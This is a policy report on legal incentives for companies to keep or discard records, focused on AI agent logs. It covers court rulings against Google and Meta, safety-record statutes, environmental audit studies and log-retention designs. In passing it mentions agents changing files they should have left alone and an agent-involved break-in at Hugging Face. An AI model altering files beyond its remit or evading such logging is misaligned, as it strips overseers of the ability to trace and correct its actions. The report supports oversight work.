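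Two other judges criticised Google without sanctioning it. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta warned that a company that leaves employees to identify and preserve evidence "does so at its own peril", as Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024) reports. Mehta also said that Google had trained its employees rather effectively not to create "bad" evidence. In an online advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema described a "systematic disregard of the evidentiary rules regarding spoliation of evidence", quoted in Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*. She had enough other evidence to rule against Google, so she did not need to decide on sanctions.

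Google lost all three cases at least in part, despite deleting the chats. Deleting them may still have been worth the risk, but nobody knows what they contained or how much worse the outcome could have been. The sanctions were also modest for a company of Google's size. The cases therefore support the model's prediction that a company may risk a penalty if it thinks keeping the records could cost it more.

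Google used all three responses. The memo discouraged employees from writing, and the chat setting deleted their messages. Edelman also recounts criticism that the company had a policy of wrongly marking sensitive information "privileged and confidential" to keep it out of discovery.

### When lawyers advise on the research itself

A 2025 ruling concerned lawyers' influence on research at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The District of Columbia had sued the company, alleging that it misled the public about its platforms' risks to young users. The District sought internal communications in which Meta's lawyers had advised employees about research on harm to teenagers, and Meta claimed attorney-client privilege.

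In October, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia Superior Court rejected Meta's claim that several documents were privileged. She applied the exception for communications that further a crime or fraud, finding that lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove certain findings to limit Meta's liability. Meta said that the discussions were ordinary legal advice and that it had not deleted or destroyed any findings.

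The ruling is more direct evidence than Google's chat settings, because it concerns what lawyers advised about the content of safety research and the reason they gave. But it was a decision about privilege, which required less proof than a finding after trial that Meta had committed fraud. It also doesn't show whether researchers elsewhere receive similar advice. Lawyers have legitimate reasons to edit a research report, for example if its conclusion goes further than its data.

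The decision could make some companies more careful about asking lawyers to suppress unfavourable results. Others may give the same advice by telephone, or avoid commissioning the research.

### Notetakers, and transcripts at the Federal Reserve

In 2026 some lawyers began removing AI notetakers from meetings before anyone discussed sensitive matters, partly because the law on privilege was unsettled and the software might record a remark incorrectly. Legal advice can therefore stop an organisation from creating a record, but no one appears to have measured how many companies follow such advice.

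Before AI notetakers became common, most meetings produced minutes or no record at all, so a company without one isn't necessarily keeping fewer records than it used to. A company that removes notetakers from a few sensitive meetings may still have many more transcripts than it had five years ago. The loss matters most if employees start to treat the transcript as the normal record and so stop taking their own notes.

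People may also leave the notetaker on but say less. The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, recorded its meetings to help staff prepare the minutes. Most members did not know that the staff also kept typed transcripts. The transcripts' existence became public in late 1993, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish each one about five years after the meeting.

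Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used this change as a natural experiment in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used software that sorts speech into topics to analyse transcripts from 1987 to 2006, when Alan Greenspan was chairman. Meetings before and after 1993 could also differ because the economy had changed, so they looked at whether behaviour changed more among newer members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations.

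Newer members prepared more. When the meeting reviewed the economy, they covered more topics and used more figures, but they took less part in the back-and-forth over interest rates. Hansen, McMahon and Prat also found that other members became more likely to take up subjects that newer members had raised, which suggests that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from caution. But an earlier study by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement once they knew that the public would read the transcripts.

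The result suggests that transcripts do not always make discussion worse. An engineer who knows that the notetaker will be on might, for example, check earlier fault reports before the meeting. But the study does not show that corporate transcripts would have the same net benefit. Committee members feared embarrassment several years later, not a lawsuit, and they could not turn off the recorder, whereas a worried manager can turn off the notetaker or discuss the fault in the corridor. The study also covered a small group of economic experts and officials who had strong reasons to look well prepared.

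### Why a company might keep its agent logs anyway

When an agent does thousands of tasks, its mistakes are hard to explain afterwards without logs. At the elevator company, for example, a log entry showed that the maintenance system had rejected three of the changes. Without that entry, an engineer might repeat the task and hope to see the same error, which may not happen if the schedule or the model has changed. Logs also help a company find out whether an agent is spending too much or has changed files it should have left alone.

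Logs can help in a lawsuit too. The elevator company's log can prove that it responded to the fault, and may also show that the problem began with the agent's vendor or the sensor's supplier. If the company has discarded the entries, the vendor and supplier can blame it more easily.

The hearsay rule also lets the company use automatic log entries in its own defence, but generally not its employees' reassuring remarks. Fear of lawsuits should therefore discourage meeting transcripts more than agent logs.

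This argument is strong for recent logs of important actions but weaker for a complete log that the company keeps for years. An engineer may need to know which file the agent changed, but may rarely need the agent's written reasoning from eight months ago. That reasoning could be the most awkward part of the log in court, for instance if the agent wrote that the sensors were dangerous and nobody read it. A company could keep everything its engineers need and still delete the text that an outside investigator would most want.

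### What is known about AI developers

There is very little direct evidence that developers of AI agents keep less detailed logs because they fear lawsuits. No public study appears to have compared developers' logging before and after a lawsuit, and no internal memo or testimony like Google's has become public. Axon's explanation of Draft One is the closest example, but it concerned drafts of police reports.

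OpenAI's conduct is ambiguous. It opposed the order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations, citing privacy and cost, and it denies the news publishers' accusation that it destroyed evidence. Those disputes concern customers' conversations, so they do not show how thoroughly OpenAI logs its own agents.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is evidence that fear of lawsuits does not always lead organisations to keep fewer records. OpenAI had detailed transcripts of its agents' actions and let METR write about them. Some of METR's figures later appeared in California's complaint, so a cautious lawyer could conclude, as breach lawyers did after Capital One, that a company should keep the logs its engineers need but not ask outsiders for a written report.

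Nobody outside the companies knows whether developers are getting that advice. Any such discussions with lawyers would probably be confidential, so the lack of public evidence is little reason to think they aren't happening. Outsiders would more easily notice if developers stopped commissioning reports like METR's.

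## How can logs be kept for oversight while limiting legal exposure?

A company is more likely to keep a log if the log adds less liability, brings more benefit, or if lacking it would hurt the company more. Lawmakers, judges and the company itself can each change some of these factors.

| Arrangement | Who sets it up | What it changes for the company |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that shields safety records | Legislature | Reduces the liability that a record adds |
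| Orders on waiver and confidentiality | Judge | Reduces the side effects of handing over a log, but not what the company owes the claimant |
| Separated and deposited logs | The company | Exposes less private text and makes the log more convincing |
| Mandatory logging | Legislature or regulator | Raises the penalty for lacking a log |

### What three safety statutes shield

The U.S. Code already keeps certain safety records out of lawsuits in cybersecurity, medicine and aviation.

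| Provision | What a claimant normally can't obtain or use | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents, 6 U.S.C. 681e | A report to the government's cybersecurity agency, and records created solely to prepare it | All other records, including system logs |
| Medical errors, 42 U.S.C. 299b-22 | Analysis that a hospital develops for a patient safety organisation and sends to it | The medical record, bills and other original records |
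| Aircraft accidents, 49 U.S.C. 1154 | The cockpit recording, unpublished parts of its transcript and the official accident report | The published transcript, and the recording too if a fair trial requires it |

The cyber provision is narrow because it protects supporting records only if their sole purpose was to prepare the report. If a hacker broke into the elevator company's maintenance system and the company reported it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), an injured passenger could not use the report but could demand the logs it was based on. The passenger could also demand an engineer's analysis if the company had used it to repair the system as well as to write the report. Mandiant's report on the Capital One breach would not have met the sole-purpose requirement either.

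Companies also have a reason to report promptly. Regulators generally can't base enforcement action on information they obtained only through the report. But if a company doesn't report and CISA has to subpoena the information, CISA may give it to the Attorney General or a regulator, who may use it for enforcement. Companies that report must also preserve data about the incident, under procedures that CISA sets by rule.

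In medicine, patient safety organisations collect reports of mistakes from hospitals and other providers and look for patterns. According to the US health department's *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product*, the legal privilege for this work exists to encourage people to report and analyse errors. Under the U.S. Code, if a nurse charts a wrong dose, the patient can obtain the chart but not the hospital's protected analysis of how the mistake happened. Sending a copy of the chart to a patient safety organisation doesn't make the chart privileged.

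The hospital can share its analysis for patient safety work without losing the protection, whereas Capital One and Clark Hill had difficulty protecting breach reports they gave to people who could fix the problem. A judge can release the analysis for a criminal trial, but only after checking privately that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

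Cockpit recordings are unusual because the law protects the raw record. Under the U.S. Code, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. A party who wants the recording has to persuade a judge, who listens in private and may release it only if the party could not otherwise get a fair trial. The Code then requires the judge to limit the recording's use to that case and to keep it under seal if it becomes evidence. The Board's conclusions cannot be used in damages suits, but its regulations allow the use of investigators' factual reports.

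These limits apply to voice and video recorders but not to the flight data recorder, which stores readings such as speed and altitude. An agent's logged actions resemble flight data, while its written reasoning and employees' conversations with it are more like cockpit talk.

### Did shielding environmental audits lead to more audits?

The best evidence on whether such shields change behaviour comes from pollution law. In the 1990s more than 20 US states passed laws to encourage companies to audit their own compliance with environmental rules. Privilege laws kept the findings confidential and out of court. Immunity laws waived penalties for violations that a company found in an audit and reported. *State Environmental Audit Privileges* (1997) recounts that supporters expected confidentiality to produce more thorough audits, while opponents objected to the secrecy.

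*National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) reports the Conference's survey of 988 manufacturing plants. The survey covered states with an audit law, states with only a policy of leniency towards companies that audit, and states with neither.

| | Audit law | Policy only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that carried out audits | 78% | 82% | 80% |
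| Plants that did so four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing plants that had ever disclosed a violation they found | 28% | 29% | 29% |

The differences in auditing were not statistically significant, and the disclosure rates were almost identical. Of the respondents who knew about their state's audit law, 62% said it had no effect on their plant's audit programme.

Stoner and Miller worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opposed these laws and paid for the survey but did not write the questions. Only 41% of the plants responded. All of them held major pollution permits and most already audited, so the laws could not have raised the auditing rate much. But *Fostering Regulatory Compliance* (Khanna and Diah, 2011) also found no significant effect on auditing in a sample of large S&P 500 companies, and found that privilege laws made compliance with the Clean Air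 Act worse.

Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, studied disclosure instead of auditing. Of about 631,000 facilities subject to hazardous waste rules, 325 had voluntarily disclosed a violation in 2001. Facilities in states with immunity laws were more likely to disclose, with immunity raising a typical facility's chance of disclosure from about 0.02% to 0.04%. This effect was not significant when the analysis included only the largest producers of waste. Privilege laws made no significant difference. Stafford reasons that confidentiality gives a company no direct reward for reporting, though it may make an audit less risky.

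Disclosing violations also reduced a facility's chance of being inspected the next year by four-fifths on average. Stafford warns that companies could exploit this by reporting minor violations to distract regulators from serious ones. She cites an earlier study in which more than 90% of disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. A leniency scheme for AI incidents could attract similarly trivial reports.

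Guerrero and Innes's *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013) is more favourable to privilege. It compares industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and finds that privilege laws tended to reduce toxic pollution and government inspections, while sweeping immunity increased both. An earlier version, *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (2008), estimates that privilege reduced inspections by 5–15% and that complete immunity increased them by 7–17%. Guerrero and Innes attribute the benefits of privilege to more self-auditing, but they did not measure audits.

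More auditing might not improve compliance much. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) found that audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance among Michigan manufacturers. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found improvement at companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves, but companies willing to make that commitment may differ from the rest in ways that explain the improvement.

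The studies give little reason to think that secrecy alone makes companies report more. Relief from penalties looks more promising, but it can weaken the incentive to avoid violations. The evidence applies only partly to agent logs, because environmental audits are often optional, while a company needs some logs to run an agent. Legal protection might matter more for written investigations after an accident, since data-breach lawyers reported changing their practice after a single ruling.

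### What injured people could lose

Shielding a company's own analysis of an accident can leave an injured person without proof, because that analysis may be the only clear explanation of what happened. A claimant who can't see it has to pay an expert to repeat the work. The usual answer is to protect the analysis but not the raw log, much as the medical statute protects the analysis but not the chart. The passenger could still use the log to prove that the agent changed the inspection interval and that the maintenance system rejected the change for three doors.

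This reply is weaker for agent logs than for medical charts. A doctor can read most charts without special equipment, but METR needed AI agents to read through the transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in. The elevator company's log is much simpler, but a small injury claim might not justify paying an expert even a modest fee to read it.

Lawmakers could reduce this disadvantage by letting claimants obtain a factual account of the accident and protecting only opinions about causes and remedies. They could also borrow the fair-trial test for cockpit recordings, so that a judge could release the analysis to a claimant who could not otherwise prove the case. Engineers would then, however, be less sure that their opinions would stay confidential.

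Companies might also label everything as safety material, much as Google allegedly overused claims of privilege. The cyber and medical statutes limit this by making protection depend on why a record was created and whether it exists separately, not on what the company calls it. Courts still have to enforce that limit, as Florida's Supreme Court did in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017) when it rejected a hospital's claim that the medical privilege covered reports of harmful incidents that state law required it to keep. An AI statute could prevent some of these disputes by listing log fields that never count as protected analysis, such as the time, the instruction, the tool the agent used and the result.

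Stoner and Miller explain that the EPA opposed audit privileges partly because they reduced public access to environmental information. A similar privilege for AI incident records could leave researchers and customers unable to check a developer's account of what happened.

De-identified records would help people find patterns, and the patient safety statute provides for a national network of databases that pools such records. But pooled data can't be used to check whether a company described a particular accident honestly. To check that, someone outside the company needs access to the original log, even if the public doesn't.

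### What a judge can order

Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal judge order that handing over privileged material in a lawsuit does not waive the privilege. The order also applies in other federal and state cases, including against people who had no part in the first one. The judge can make it apply even if a company was careless in handing over the material.

Such an order would help with the elevator company's agent log, which may contain a copy of the lawyer's advice. Without the order, the company's lawyers might feel obliged to read every entry before handing over the log. With it, they could search for the lawyer's name and likely phrases, hand over the entries that didn't match, and demand back any privileged ones they had missed. This makes a large log cheaper to produce, but it doesn't protect entries that were never privileged, such as the one about the changed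 interval.

A 502(d) order also does not cover material a company gives a regulator when there is no lawsuit. Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily shows privileged material to the government loses the privilege against everyone else. The drafters of Rule 502 considered an exception but left it out. Congress has made exceptions for banks that share material with their supervisors and for reports to CISA under the cyber statute. An AI regulator that wanted to see lawyers' analyses of an incident would probably need a similar exception.

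A confidentiality order, or protective order, can protect trade secrets and customers' privacy and prevent some bad publicity, but it does not weaken the passenger's claim.

A very broad order could also hide a danger from other passengers. A Florida statute forbids court orders that conceal a public hazard. In the elevator case, the judge could keep customers' names and the vendor's code confidential but let the passenger's lawyer show the relevant entries to the state elevator inspector.

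### Separating and depositing the elevator company's log

The elevator company can reduce its exposure without a new law by splitting its log into parts, so that it can treat a changed inspection interval differently from an employee's stray remark. The periods below are illustrative, and a longer legal retention period or a litigation hold would override them.

| Part of the log | Kept for | Who can read it |
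|---|---|---|
| Actions: time, account, model version, tool, old and new values, result and approval | Six years | Maintenance engineers and the safety manager |
| Inputs: the instruction and an exact copy of each document the agent read | Three years | The safety manager, after a lawyer has separated any legal advice |
| The agent's written reasoning | One year | The safety manager and incident investigators, who must record why they need it |
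| Employees' other conversations with the agent | 90 days | The employee, and investigators after an incident |

The action entries are kept longest because they contain little private text and are the most useful for tracing an accident. The inputs are kept longer than the reasoning because an expert can use them to rerun the agent, whereas the agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted. Each retention period needs to cover the time between the agent's action and an accident, but not the years between the accident and a lawsuit, because a serious accident normally triggers the duty to preserve evidence.

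When the door injures the passenger in the fourth month, the safety manager suspends deletion for all four parts. The log still shows the change to the interval, the summary that the agent read and the reasoning it wrote. But if an engineer had asked the agent about faulty sensors on the day of the meeting and no action had followed, that conversation would already have been deleted. It might have helped the passenger's claim, so the design protects the company partly in a way that puts the passenger at a disadvantage.

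Actions and content can be hard to separate. If the agent sends an email, the text of the email is part of the action. The company can store the text with the inputs and put only its hash in the action log. A hash remains useful after the company deletes the text. If the log contains a hash of the meeting summary and the supplier still has a copy, an expert can use the hash to check whether that copy is the version the agent read. The hashes will match only if the two files are identical.

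Keeping legal advice away from the agent is safer than removing it from the log later. The company could have stopped the notetaker when the supplier's engineer left, started a new session for the lawyer, and let the agent read only the first summary.

Restricting access makes it more likely that nobody will notice a warning in the agent's reasoning. The company could have software scan the reasoning for safety concerns and alert the safety manager.

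The company could also send encrypted copies of the actions, inputs and reasoning each night to an independent holder, such as a records firm or an industry safety body. The holder would delete each part on schedule, and the company could not shorten the schedule on its own. The cost model predicts that the company will be tempted to delete a log once engineers have finished with it, and this arrangement guards against that.

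Encryption keeps the holder from browsing the log, but the company could make the deposited copy useless by destroying the key. Secret sharing prevents this by dividing the key into pieces. If the company, the holder and an outside auditor each have one piece, and any two pieces are enough to recover the key, the holder and the auditor can recover it without the company.

In a simplified example, the key is 7 and the pieces are points on the line y = 7 + 3x. The company has the point (1, 10), the holder has (2, 13) and the auditor has (3, 16). Any two of them can use their points to work out the line and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, so that one piece reveals nothing about the key.

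The holder and the auditor could therefore open the log without the company's help. Their contracts should say when they may do so, for example after a court order or a regulator's lawful demand.

The passenger could still demand the log from the company or subpoena the holder. Patient safety organisations have statutory protection against most such demands, but an ordinary records firm does not. A deposit mainly helps by giving a judge, an insurer or a regulator more reason to believe the log. But the company has to pay for the service, and a holder with many customers is an attractive target for hackers.

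### Making gaps costly

A company that expects its log to be damaging may reject every voluntary arrangement. Mandatory logging, backed by a penalty such as the EU's presumption of a defect, gives the company more to lose by refusing.

Unlike a penalty in a lawsuit, a fine after a routine inspection doesn't depend on an accident. In the invented elevator example, with a 10% chance of a lawsuit, the company's expected cost was $20,000 lower if it discarded the log. Suppose there were also a 5% chance that an inspector would notice the missing log and impose a $500,000 fine. That would add $25,000 to the expected cost of discarding the log, so keeping it would be $5,000 cheaper.

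The environmental studies suggest that inspections influence companies. In the survey that Stoner and Miller describe, 90% of plants said a very important reason for auditing was to find and correct violations before inspectors did. Stafford found that facilities with more past inspections were more likely to disclose violations.

The EPA has also combined inspections with leniency. In 1996 one of its regional offices told 22 Midwestern steel mini-mills that inspections would follow in 1997, and offered reduced penalties for violations the mills found and corrected. Twelve companies disclosed violations and paid no penalties for them. The programme had no comparison group, so some might have come forward anyway.

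An inspector could look for gaps by checking a random sample of changes in the maintenance system's own history against the agent log.

The law would also have to specify which fields logs must contain. It could require actions and inputs but exclude most employee conversations, which would limit the conflict with privacy law. Logging systems can fail by accident, so a sensible rule would require companies to report outages promptly and reserve the heaviest penalties for deliberate gaps.

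A law can also require logging while limiting how the logs are used in litigation. Federal rules require airliners to carry cockpit voice recorders, and a federal statute restricts how litigants can use the recordings. This gives pilots and airlines some protection, but they can't avoid legal exposure by choosing not to record.

### Protections in AI laws and bills

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that doesn't stop a claimant from seeking the underlying logs in discovery. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would protect employees from retaliation for reporting certain AI dangers or violations. It might help reveal missing logs, but it would not reduce a company's liability for keeping logs.

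Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, was closer to an environmental immunity law. If AI developers published specified documents about their models, it would have protected them from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors used their products. Those documents describe a model in general, so they would not show what the model did for a particular patient.

Congress considered broader bills in 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one House bill would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

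*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. If injured people could sue under that duty, agent logs would become more useful to them and riskier for companies to keep.

It is unclear whether any pending federal bill, including the FRONTIER Act (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*), would shield incident reports or agent logs from lawsuits. A shield's effect would depend on whether it covered engineers' notes as well as the report, and whether it expressly left the original log open to discovery.

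The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations called for mandatory, independent audits of AI models in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They objected that voluntary transparency commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A legal shield for incident reports would be compatible with their demand as long as companies could not also withhold the original logs from auditors.
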